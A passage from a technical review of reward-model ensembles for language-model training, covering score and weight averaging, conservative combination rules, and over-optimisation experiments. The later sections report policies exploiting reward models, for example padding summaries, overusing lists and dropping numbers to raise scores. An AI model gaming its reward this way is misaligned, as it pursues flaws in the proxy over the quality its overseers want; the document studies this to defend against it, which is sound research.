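| Both, plain average | 82.6 | 80.7 |
| Plain average with Qwen3-8B added | 82.6 | 82.7 |

The plain average beats the better member by 1.6 points on the multimodal benchmarks but falls 0.4 points short of it on text. On VL-RewardBench, both members score 79.9 and averaging them raises the score to 83.4, which suggests that they have different weaknesses. On Multimodal RewardBench, Qwen2.5-VL scores 72.6 and the other member 66.7, and the average scores 71.5, lower than Qwen2.5-VL alone. On the third multimodal benchmark, the score rises from 90.6 to 92.9, but the benchmark has only about 170 pairs, so the gain comes from four of them.

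Zhang and colleagues describe the gains as substantial on both image and text benchmarks, but on text the gain is substantial only relative to the weaker member. A developer who used Qwen2.5-VL for prompts with images and InternVL3 for the rest would score 81.0 on images and 81.1 on text, which is somewhat worse on images than the averaged ensemble and slightly better on text. The team also recommends choosing the reward model by input type.

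The text average rose by 2 points when the team added Qwen3-8B, a language model they had trained only on the text pairs. The multimodal scores did not change, because Qwen3-8B cannot process images. The team attributes the gain to the ensemble's greater diversity. But they had also found that language models score text better than image-capable models trained on the same text, so Qwen3-8B may simply be better at text than the other two members. If so, the ensemble might not beat Qwen3-8B alone, and the comparison doesn't include that model's own score.

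The results of the weighted versions are harder to explain. Weighting by accuracy lowered the text score by 3.1 points compared with the plain average, even though the two methods can be nearly the same. Accuracies of 90 and 80 percent, for example, would produce weights of 0.53 and 0.47. The paper doesn't report the weights or whether the scores were rescaled, so the cause of the drop is unclear. The results give no sign that choosing weights on held-out data helps.

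A second ensemble paired Qwen2.5-VL-7B with its predecessor, Qwen2-VL-7B. The older model scored 1.2 to 4.1 points lower on all three multimodal benchmarks. The ensemble still beat the newer model on each, by 2.3 points on VL-RewardBench, 1.2 on the benchmark with 170 pairs and 0.8 on Multimodal RewardBench. These gains average 1.4 points, close to those of the first ensemble, even though both models are from the same family. All the results come from single training runs.

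### When members share one pretrained model

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) studied whether disagreement between ensemble members shows where a reward model is likely to be wrong. If it does, developers could save money by having annotators label only the pairs on which the members disagree most. The result was negative for members fine-tuned from a single model.

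The task was to choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. The ensemble's members all started from one small version of Gopher, DeepMind's language model, each with a new final layer. The main model had 417 million parameters. Each pair of summaries had a weight of either 2 or 0, drawn at random for each member, so every member trained on about half the data. The ensemble then selected 4,096 pairs for labelling by one of two methods. The first used the variance of the members' predictions, and the second picked a random member and took the pair with the response it scored highest. Neither method did significantly better than choosing pairs at random, over five seeds.

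A second experiment tested the uncertainty estimates directly. A reward model trained on all the human data supplied labels with known probabilities, and the ensemble learned from a subset. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and their error was 0.25 with three members and reached at most 0.36 with 42. At best, disagreement explained about 13 percent of the variation in error.

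The variance formula may explain this. If the members' errors have variance s² and correlation ρ, the expected variance between members is (1 − ρ)s². At a correlation of 0.8, disagreement reflects only a fifth of the error variance, and the rest comes from errors that all the members share. Gleave and Irving also suspected that the common pretrained model was responsible and suggested pretraining several models, but did not test this. They note that a similar ensemble method had helped in most of the simulated robotics and Atari tasks in earlier work. Networks in that kind of research are usually trained from scratch.

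The experiments were not designed to measure whether averaging improves accuracy, so this result does not show that it fails to. The ensemble's combined probabilities were well calibrated. The result is compatible with the gains in BaseReward, which used members from different pretrained models and tested whether their average ranked the responses in each pair correctly.

### Several heads or adapters on one network

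Separate reward models need a lot of memory, but ensemble members can use less by sharing a single network, with each member having only its own reward head. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten separate models built from Gemma-2B-it took up about 90 gigabytes, while one network with ten heads took up 9.34 gigabytes. The ten heads had 20,480 trainable parameters in total.

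Each head has 2,048 parameters, one for each component of the network's internal state. If the network stays frozen, training a head amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the internal states for two responses. With far more training pairs than parameters, this problem normally has a single best solution, which every head approaches from any starting point. Heads trained on the same data therefore agree increasingly as training continues. Training each head on different pairs keeps the heads different, but they still can't use information that the shared network does not represent.

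Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, trained the shared network along with its heads. They compared three heads with three full reward models, using the lowest of the three scores as the reward for a policy. The reward models and the policy came from Meta's OPT family and had 1.3 billion parameters each. A gold reward model with 6.7 billion parameters scored the policy's responses to general instructions. Over three seeds, the policies trained with the two ensembles received similar gold rewards. The shared version needed one pass through the preference data, while they trained each full model for three.

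The agreement between the two ensembles suggests that sharing the network loses little when all members would start from the same model anyway. The paper does not report preference accuracy for either ensemble, so it can't show how much the heads improve accuracy on test pairs. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that ensembles might work better on their varied instructions than on the summaries Gleave and Irving used, but the two experiments differ in many other ways.

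Ensemble members with their own low-rank adapters can learn different features, because adapters, unlike separate heads, change the internal states throughout the network. Each member keeps the shared weight matrices W frozen and learns a correction BA that is added to W, where B has only a few columns and A only a few rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter adds 131,072 parameters to nearly 17 million, or 0.8 percent. Ahmed and colleagues mention a related method that builds reward-model ensembles in this way. Because the internal states differ, each member needs its own pass through the network, whereas separate heads can all use the result of one pass.

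### Averaging weights instead of scores

Ramé and colleagues avoid the extra memory and forward passes that an ensemble needs. They fine-tune several reward models from one pretrained model, average their weights and keep only the resulting network, which they call a weight averaged reward model (WARM).

Networks trained from scratch can compute similar functions with their hidden units in a different order. Averaging their weights therefore mixes unrelated units, and the resulting network usually performs much worse than either original. Fine-tuned models are easier to average because they all start from the same arrangement of units and their weights move only a little. Models on the straight line between two fine-tuned models' weights were at least as accurate as interpolating between the two accuracies would predict, a property called linear mode connectivity.

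For small differences between runs, a short calculation shows why the averaged network behaves like an ensemble. Let φ̄ be the mean of the members' weights φ₁ to φ_k. Each member's score is approximately

r(φᵢ) ≈ r(φ̄) + ∇r(φ̄) · (φᵢ − φ̄).

The differences φᵢ − φ̄ add up to zero, so averaging the members' scores cancels the second term and leaves r(φ̄). The averaged network therefore gives roughly the same score as the ensemble, as long as the runs are close enough for the approximation to hold.

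Models fine-tuned on the same task can have a region of high loss between their weights. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found such pairs among text classifiers on three tasks in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. The models fell into clusters, and each cluster used a different strategy for unfamiliar examples. Averaging the weights of models from different clusters would presumably give a poor model, so developers should check the averaged network's accuracy before relying on it.

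To keep their runs compatible, Ramé and colleagues give all members the same final layer and vary learning rates and dropout only within a narrow range. They train the final layer first, with the rest of the network frozen, so that it does not distort the network's features early in fine-tuning. Some members start from earlier checkpoints of the supervised fine-tuning that precedes reward modelling, which adds diversity without another pretraining run. Averaging checkpoints from a single reward-model run gave lower accuracy, because those checkpoints are too similar or, if they come from early in the run, too weak.

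#### Clean and corrupted labels

The experiments used PaLM-XXS, a small Google language model, to score summaries of Reddit posts, and a much larger PaLM model supplied the preference labels. With clean labels, averaging the models' weights was only very slightly more accurate than averaging their scores on summaries from new policies. When the team averaged up to ten models in various orders, accuracy stayed between about 75.2 and 76.8 percent. Starting with the most accurate models and adding weaker ones later worked best.

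The team then reversed a quarter of the training labels. Two individual models reproduced nearly half of the reversed labels, which suggests they had memorised many of them. Averaging the models' scores preserved more of this memorisation than averaging their weights. Weight averaging was slightly worse on the correctly labelled training pairs but better on summaries from new policies.

A simplified model accounts for the difference between averaging weights and averaging scores. Suppose a training run learns to use a given feature with probability p. When a large ensemble averages scores, the feature counts in proportion to p. Weight averaging instead averages each layer separately. In a two-layer network, a feature contributes only if both layers use it, so it counts in proportion to p². A feature that 90 percent of runs learn therefore counts nine times as much as one that 30 percent learn,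 compared with three times under score averaging. If models memorise wrong labels through features peculiar to one run, weight averaging suppresses those features. The derivation assumes unrelated features and infinitely many members, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

In Ramé and colleagues' comparisons, weight averaging leads score averaging by at most about two points, although they call it "far better" on new data. The wrong labels reduced accuracy on new summaries from around 76 percent to around 71, and neither form of averaging recovered more than a small part of that loss.

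#### Selecting responses and training a policy

WARM made a larger difference when the team used it to improve summaries. In best-of-n sampling with up to 1,000 summaries per post, the large labelling model rated WARM's choice above a random summary up to 92.5 percent of the time. Summaries chosen by the best single reward models, or by averaging two models' scores, won no more than half of their comparisons against those chosen by a six-member WARM, whether the labels were clean or corrupted.

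In reinforcement learning, the policy trained with six-member WARM for 3,500 steps won 79.4 percent of comparisons against a policy trained with the best single reward model for 3,000 steps. With ten members, the rewards took longer to collapse but peaked no higher, perhaps because the four additional models were less accurate. Policies trained on the average score of two reward models still began to exploit those models early, and WARM with two members did better.

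A win rate of 79.4 percent is surprisingly high for reward models that differ by about a point in accuracy. However, the model that judged the summaries had also labelled the training data, so the result shows how well each policy matched that model's preferences, not people's. The team tried score averaging with only two models because of its computing demands, so it's unclear how much of the advantage of averaging six models' weights would also come from averaging six models' scores. All the experiments concern short summaries. Weight averaging also can't correct a bias that every run acquires, such as a preference for longer summaries, and it can't combine models with different architectures.

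### Repeated verdicts from one model

A reward model with a linear head always gives the same response the same score, but a generative reward model writes a critique before its score, so sampling it several times gives different scores. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, used this variation to build an ensemble from one model, DeepSeek-GRM-27B. In each sample, the model writes its own criteria, critiques the responses and scores each from 1 to 10. Each response's scores are added across samples, and the response with the highest total is chosen. The table gives the average over four sets of reward-model tests, including RewardBench.

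| Method | 1 sample | 8 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language-model judge | 67.0 | 67.6 | not reported |
| Critique followed by a linear head | 68.5 | 68.8 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B with filtering | not applicable | 72.0 | 72.8 |

Eight samples raised DeepSeek-GRM's score by 2.7 points over a single sample, and another 24 added only 0.4. However, the single-sample baseline is somewhat unfair because sampling makes each verdict noisier. The same model scored 69.9 when it always chose the most likely next word, and 32 samples improved on that by 1.1 points.

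Part of the gain may come from breaking ties. On a scale from 1 to 10, two responses often get the same score, and the evaluation then picks one at random. A sum of 32 sampled scores has many more possible values, so ties are less likely. The model that writes a critique and then scores the response with a linear head gained little from repeated sampling, because its scores hardly changed even when the critique did.

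Filtering brought a larger improvement than the extra votes. The team trained a separate reward model to recognise sound critiques and counted only the half it rated highest, which added 1.8 points at 32 samples. Averaging votes from one model can't remove a mistake that appears in most of its critiques, but a second model brings in information of its own. *MR. Judge* (2025) also reports that a majority vote over repeated verdicts improved a multimodal judge's accuracy on VL-RewardBench.

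### The cost compared with one larger model

Ensemble types differ greatly in how much memory and computation they need. For k members or samples, the table lists how many networks must be in memory and how much computation it takes to score one response.

| Form | Networks in memory | Work per response |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | k | k passes |
| Low-rank adapters | 1, plus small adapters | k passes |
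| Several heads | 1, plus small heads | 1 pass |
| Averaged weights | 1 | 1 pass |
| Repeated verdicts | 1 | k written critiques |

The computation in one pass through a model grows roughly in proportion to its number of parameters. Five separate models with 8 billion parameters each therefore need about as much computation as one model with 40 billion, so a developer could use the larger model instead.

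In the summary experiments, Ramé and colleagues also trained a reward model from PaLM-XS, which is larger than PaLM-XXS, as an independent check on their policies. It reached 80.1 percent accuracy on the same new summaries, over 3 points more than any average of up to ten small models. Gleave and Irving likewise saw accuracy rise from 61.8 to 64.8 percent when they tripled the size of a single reward model, although the uncertainty across seeds was nearly as large as the gain. Weight averaging is still useful because it can be applied to the larger model without slowing it down.

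Ensembling and using a larger model give closer results on images. In another BaseReward experiment, moving from the 7-billion to the 32-billion version of Qwen2.5-VL raised the multimodal average by 0.9 points, from 80.2 to 81.1. Averaging two models totaling 15 billion parameters gained 1.6 points over the better one. The larger model improved text results much more, from 63.0 to 69.1. The two experiments used different training data, so their gains are only roughly comparable.

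Liu and colleagues found that 32 sampled verdicts from the 27-billion-parameter model matched a 671-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-V3, on RewardBench. The smaller model needs far less memory, but its 32 critiques take over 20 times as much computation as one critique of the same length from DeepSeek-V3, which uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each word or word fragment.

These computing demands matter most in reinforcement learning, where the reward model must score every response the policy produces. Zhang and colleagues trained their policy with a single BaseReward model because they lacked the computing power to use the ensemble.

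## Ensembles as a defence against over-optimisation

Researchers who run several reward models on every response usually want a policy that keeps improving by the true standard as training raises its reward. A point or two of extra accuracy would rarely justify the compute. Accuracy tests use a fixed set of responses, but optimisation searches for the responses with the highest scores, and some of those scores are high only because the reward model is wrong. Ensemble members that agree on most test pairs may disagree about such responses.

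### Measuring the damage with a gold reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation without paying annotators at every step. In place of people, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as chosen. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on these labels, with sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the policy's responses with the gold model. Because the gold score defines response quality in this setup, they could see exactly when a higher proxy score stopped meaning a better response.

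To express how far a policy has moved from its starting point, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) distance. For each response that the new policy writes, they take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its original probability, and then average over responses. For best-of-n sampling the distance is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d for the square root of the KL distance, the gold score under best-of-n sampling followed the formula

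gold score = d × (a − b × d),

where a and b are constants for a given proxy and the initial policy scores zero. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at twice that value. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the peak is 1.25 at a KL distance of 6.25, or an n of about 1,400. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces d inside the brackets. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the decline set in later. The size of the policy made little difference: policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same KL distance.

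Two kinds of error contribute to this curve. The first is random error, which gives some responses high scores by luck. If quality and random error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, half of any increase in the proxy score is real and half is luck. Random error makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it can't make the gold score fall. A fall requires the second kind of error, which grows as the policy moves away from the responses the reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. An ensemble should be good at averaging out random error, but its members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

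### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared averaging with two conservative rules, which lower the reward when members disagree. For k members with scores r₁ to r_k, the three rules are:

mean = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

minimum = the lowest of r₁, …, r_k

penalised mean = mean − λ × variance

The variance is the average squared difference between the members' scores and their mean, and the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table applies the rules to four invented responses to one prompt, with λ = 0.5 and all members' scores on a common scale.

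| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Bad, overrated by one member | 0.1, 0.3, 0.0, 0.2, 5.4 | 1.20 | 0.0 | −1.01 |
| Excellent, underrated by one member | 2.0, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1, −0.7 | 1.50 | −0.7 | 0.89 |
| Bad, overrated by all members | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.00 | 2.9 | 3.00 |

The fifth member scores the first bad response 4.6 points above the good one. Averaging reduces this lead to 0.2, so a policy trained on the mean would still learn to write the bad response. Both conservative rules rank the good response first, but this wrongly puts it above the excellent response. The mean orders those two correctly. No rule rejects the last response, because the members' scores for it agree. The conservative rules also need every member's score, so they can't be used with WARM, which keeps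 only one averaged network.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

combined reward = −β × log[(exp(−r₁/β) + … + exp(−r_k/β)) / k].

A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces to the penalised mean with λ = 1/(2β). If one member's score is very different from the rest, the distribution is far from normal and the penalised mean is too low. For the bad response that one member overrates, the full formula with β = 1 gives 0.37, while the penalised mean with the matching λ of 0.5 gives −1.01, lower than any member's score.

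The number of responses searched also affects how much an ensemble can help. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) consider choosing the best of n responses by an averaged score whose errors have variance v. Apart from any constant offset for the prompt, the chosen response's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v log n) on average, provided that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. For a single model with v = 1, this limit is 2.4 at n = 16 and 4.3 at n = 12,500. Averaging five members whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 reduces v to 0.36, which lowers the limit by 0.9 at n = 16 and by 1.7 at n = 12,500. With a correlation of 0.8, which is more typical of members that differ only in their fine-tuning seed, the reductions are 0.2 and 0.4. Upper limits don't predict the actual error, but these suggest why an ensemble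 that hardly changes accuracy could matter more under heavy optimisation.

### Small reward models with synthetic labels

Coste and colleagues used open models to run a version of Gao and colleagues' experiment, in which they tested the three rules. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion and the proxies 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. In one version of the dataset, they reversed a random 25 percent of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

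The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 responses per prompt, a KL distance of 8.4. With 44-million-parameter proxies and clean labels, all three rules ended with gold scores about 30 percent above the average for single reward models. With noisy labels, the advantage was up to 75 percent. The minimum and the penalised mean showed no over-optimisation with either clean or noisy labels, but the plain mean over-optimised with noisy labels, as in the worked example.

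These percentages were measured after sampling 12,500 responses per prompt. By then, over-optimisation had been lowering the gold scores obtained with single reward models, so a developer who stopped earlier would probably gain less from an ensemble. Few applications would sample that many responses, because generating and scoring them for 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The percentages also depend on where zero falls on the reward scale.

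In reinforcement learning, the usual protection against over-optimisation is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward when the policy makes a response much more likely than it was at the start:

penalised reward = r(x, y) − β × log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

Here π is the current policy, π₀ is the initial one and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose a response has 100 tokens and each has become 22 percent more likely. The logarithm is then about 20, so a weight of 0.01 subtracts 0.2 from the reward and a weight of 0.2 subtracts 4. The penalty is the same whether the policy has moved towards a better answer or towards an error in the reward model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early and did not raise the gold score at a given KL distance, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

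Coste and colleagues found that the conservative rules reduced over-optimisation in reinforcement learning but did not eliminate it without a KL penalty. With the ensemble, a penalty weight of 0.01 was enough to prevent over-optimisation, with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and the policy improved much less as a result.

The disagreement among members during training fits this explanation. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores rose about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised their mean, but only about 20 percent when it optimised the penalised mean with λ = 0.1. The penalty kept the policy away from responses on which the members disagreed. Hahami and colleagues suggest tying λ to the KL weight, although they allow for separate constants. Their paper contains no experiments, and at a KL weight of 0.01 the suggested link would make λ equal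 to 50, which is 500 times the value that worked here.

Four members did noticeably better than three, but a fifth usually added little, and many values of λ worked. The conservative rules still helped when the proxies had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy. However, the team trained each reward model for five passes through the data, where one is common. With a quarter of the labels wrong, this may have led each member to memorise different errors and made the ensemble look more useful than it would be with more careful training.

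### Human labels and repeated pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and larger reward models, and came to a more cautious conclusion. They pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), then fine-tuned each copy with five seeds, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant and writing factually accurate news summaries. They trained the factuality models on labels for whether one text follows from another, and the models for the other two tasks on preference pairs.

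Within each group of 25, the models were almost equally accurate on familiar data, but they differed in which responses they scored highest. When two 3-billion-parameter models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 Reddit summaries, they chose the same one 40 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for models that shared a pretraining seed. When a model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice an average of 2.2 points higher than a random summary. This gain was 89 percent as large when measured by models that shared its pretraining seed, and 76 percent as large when measured by models with other pretraining seeds.

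The team compared ensembles of five reward models that differed only in fine-tuning seed with ensembles of five that also differed in pretraining seed. The table shows how often the response chosen by each method beat one from the initial policy, using best-of-64 sampling for Reddit summaries and best-of-32 for the assistant. The ensembles in the table average their members' scores. A larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data judged the responses.

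| Task | Parameters per reward model | Single model (%) | Different fine-tuning seeds (%) | Different pretraining seeds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| Reddit summaries | 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Reddit summaries | 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Assistant | 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Assistant | 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
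| Assistant | 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

Ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds gained 1.4 to 2.6 points over a single model, and those with different pretraining seeds gained 2.5 to 5.8. A larger reward model is again a serious alternative. On Reddit summaries, one model with 3 billion parameters did about as well as five with 770 million each, even though the five together need somewhat more computation and five pretraining runs. On the assistant task, the five smaller models were 1.3 points ahead.

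Conservative rules brought little benefit here. The mean usually gave the best or nearly the best results, and the minimum was generally worse. On Reddit summaries, with 3-billion-parameter reward models pretrained from different seeds, the minimum won 88.3 percent of comparisons and the mean won 90.0 percent. The conservative rules did slightly better than the mean only on this task with smaller reward models, whose individual errors may be a bigger problem.

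Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further from their starting points, and some began to get worse. The next table shows the judge's average reward for assistant policies trained with the smallest reward models. A lower KL weight lets the policy move further.

| KL weight | Single model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
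| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, all three methods gave nearly the same result. As the penalty weakened, the policy trained with a single model collapsed first, followed by the one trained with an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed. Varying the pretraining seed allowed a weaker penalty and a higher peak reward, but the reward still fell when the penalty weight went from 0.05 to 0.025. Better reward models also delayed over-optimisation. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the ensembles' rewards were still rising at a weight of 0.01, while the single model's had begun to fall.

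### Errors that every member shares

To see what the policies had learned, Eisenstein and colleagues examined their responses during training with 770-million-parameter reward models. They found several exploits that even the ensembles with different pretraining seeds failed to prevent:

- The assistant wrote about half of its answers as lists. In the preference data, only about 8 percent of responses were lists, whether people had chosen or rejected them.
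- Reddit summaries became about twice as long, and the longest passage copied from the post also doubled.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer details has fewer chances to be wrong.

For example, chosen Reddit summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, so every ensemble member could learn to reward length. The policy then wrote summaries far longer than typical examples in the data, and the members all extrapolated in the same way. Because their scores agreed, neither taking the minimum score nor penalising variance could correct the error. On the factuality task, where short, vague summaries scored well under every reward model, ensembles gave only small improvements.

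Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can detect errors shared by every member from the members' scores alone. If a response's true quality were one point lower and every member's error one point higher, all the scores would be the same. Only outside evidence, such as a human judgement or a check for correctness, can distinguish the two cases. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), adding unbiased members to an ensemble brings the policy's true reward towards the best attainable value, with a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n members. If the members share a bias, adding more of them instead brings the policy towards the one that is best by the biased standard.

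An evaluator trained on the same preferences as the reward models can share the bias too, and so make a policy look better than it is. When Eisenstein and colleagues repeated some comparisons with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen the preference data, ensembles still did better than single reward models, but over-optimisation in reinforcement learning appeared greater than it had with the large T5 judge. Afrin and Shihab point out that measuring every ensemble member against the same noisy judge adds the judge's random errors to all of them, so the members seem to share more errors than they do.

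### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Coste and colleagues write that conservative ensembles practically eliminate over-optimisation, while Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles only reduce it. Their results are more similar than these conclusions imply. In both studies, ensembles beat single reward models, but reinforcement learning with an ensemble could still over-optimise if the KL penalty was absent or too weak. It is still unclear why a small KL penalty was enough in Coste and colleagues' study, while the policies in Eisenstein and colleagues' study learned obvious exploits despite it.

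The source of the labels is probably the most important difference. When a gold reward model supplies both the labels and the final score, its biases count as the truth. If it scores lists highly, a policy that writes more lists counts as improved. The artificial noise randomly reversed a quarter of the labels, which doesn't change which response wins most often, so enough data would average it out. But human preferences contain regular patterns, such as a slight tendency to choose longer summaries, and additional ensemble members trained on the same preferences will learn the same patterns.

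The size of the reward models may have contributed. Most of Coste and colleagues' results come from proxy models with 44 million parameters, a fifth the size of the smallest T5 models. Small models trained on noisy labels probably have larger errors specific to each model, which an ensemble can remove.

The source of diversity can't explain the disagreement. Coste and colleagues reported the more favourable results even though they varied only the fine-tuning seed, which Eisenstein and colleagues found to be the less effective choice. The amount of training is a more plausible explanation. Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy roughly to convergence at a fixed KL weight, while Coste and colleagues followed the scores over 3,000 steps. A policy that hasn't finished training may not yet exploit every flaw in the reward models. Because the two studies differ in all these ways at once,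 comparing them can't show how much each difference matters.

### Later tests

*Reusing Embeddings* (2025), a small replication, trained ensembles of ten models on fixed numerical representations of responses. Each model was built from decision trees or was a small neural network, instead of a full language model. Ensembles again reduced over-optimisation, which the paper attributes to conservative scoring. The benefit shrank when fewer than 5 percent of the labels were wrong, which supports the idea that it depends on label noise. Developers with clean labels may therefore have less to gain from ensembles, although labels that are clean in this sense can still be systematically biased.

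*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* examined whether an ensemble makes the outcome of training more predictable. Its ten members, which the paper describes as independently trained, are reward heads on one frozen network. The reward gap between chosen and rejected responses varied across heads, so constant offsets can't explain all of their disagreement. But the heads trained together for only half a pass through the data at a low learning rate, so some of the disagreement may be left over from their random starting weights.

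The method uses the members' variance to adjust the KL penalty instead of subtracting it from the reward:

adjusted reward = mean score − variance × log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

The method lets the policy change freely where ensemble members agree but penalises it heavily for making a disputed response more likely. The team trained 80 copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with this method and 80 with an ordinary KL penalty, then scored the results with a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model. The average reward was about the same, at 0.34 and 0.31, but 29 percent of the policies trained with the ordinary penalty ended up worse than the initial policy, compared with 5 percent of those trained with this method.

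For a developer who can do only one training run, fewer bad outcomes are valuable even without a better average. But the comparison may not be entirely fair, because the new method may have penalised movement about four times as strongly overall. The ordinary penalty has a weight of 1 in the published algorithm, while the members' variance was typically around 4 on the chat responses the team examined. A stronger ordinary penalty might also have made the results more consistent.

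Work from 2026 uses newer models but mostly addresses related questions. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) used three reward models built from Qwen3-1.7B, each trained on a different random sample of the data, to provide both the reward and a measure of uncertainty. It reports that policies first trained to stay close to a reference model exploited the reward more during later reinforcement learning. Such initial training therefore doesn't guarantee protection against later over-optimisation, even when an ensemble supplies the reward.

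Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the gold-reward-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and single Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They increased the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could reach. This peak grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, this formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation, but the plain logarithm explained almost as much, 99.0 percent.

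Their theoretical model sets an upper limit on the true reward that any policy can gain from a given number of comparisons. The limit applies however the reward model uses the data, so an ensemble trained on the same comparisons could bring a policy closer to the limit but could not raise it. The model assumes that a label gives no information about responses outside the dataset, whereas real reward models generalise to new responses. Under that assumption, 500 times as many comparisons would extend the useful KL distance by log 500, or about 6.2.

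## What changes in data and base model achieve

A new loss or an ensemble can use only the information that the preference pairs and the base model contain. Several teams have kept the plain Bradley-Terry loss and changed the pairs or the base model instead. These changes often make several times more difference to accuracy than changing the loss does, although some of the differences shrink on a different test.

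### How Skywork-Reward chose its 80,000 pairs

Besides comparing losses, Liu and colleagues trained two base models on three sets of pairs with the plain loss. The largest set, Preference 700K, is a public mixture of eight datasets, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied more than half of its labels. The other two are a set of 378,000 pairs that the team assembled from seven other public datasets and a subset of about 80,000 that they selected from it. The table gives the RewardBench scores.

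| Base model | Training pairs | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 700,000 | 86.9 | 98.0 | 67.3 | 89.4 | 93.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 378,000 | 91.8 | 94.6 | 84.5 | 91.5 | 96.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80,000 | 92.5 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 700,000 | 88.1 | 97.5 | 71.7 | 90.0 | 93.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 378,000 | 92.6 | 94.4 | 87.5 | 91.9 | 96.7 |
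| Gemma-2-27B | 80,000 | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |

Most of the improvement came from switching datasets, which raised the averages by 4.9 and 4.5 points. Selecting pairs from the new datasets added 0.7 and 1.2 points, which could be chance because each result comes from a single run. But the team made two passes over both the full and the selected sets, so the selected pairs did at least as well with about a fifth of the training.

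The synthetic Magpie pairs, for which Llama models wrote both the questions and the answers, made up about 93 percent of the 378,000. The team ranked them by the mean of the two scores that the reward model ArmoRM had already given each pair's answers. This favours pairs of high-scoring answers over pairs with a wide gap, so a pair scored 0.18 and 0.17 ranks above one scored 0.20 and 0.10. ArmoRM often scored answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama above those from 70-billion-parameter ones. The team treated this as a bias and subtracted 0.1 from the small model's scores and 0.05 from those of the older large model. They then kept the top 30 percent of the mathematics pairs and of the coding pairs, and the top 10 percent of the rest. Half of the selected Magpie pairs are about mathematics, and only 42 come from the 8-billion-parameter model.

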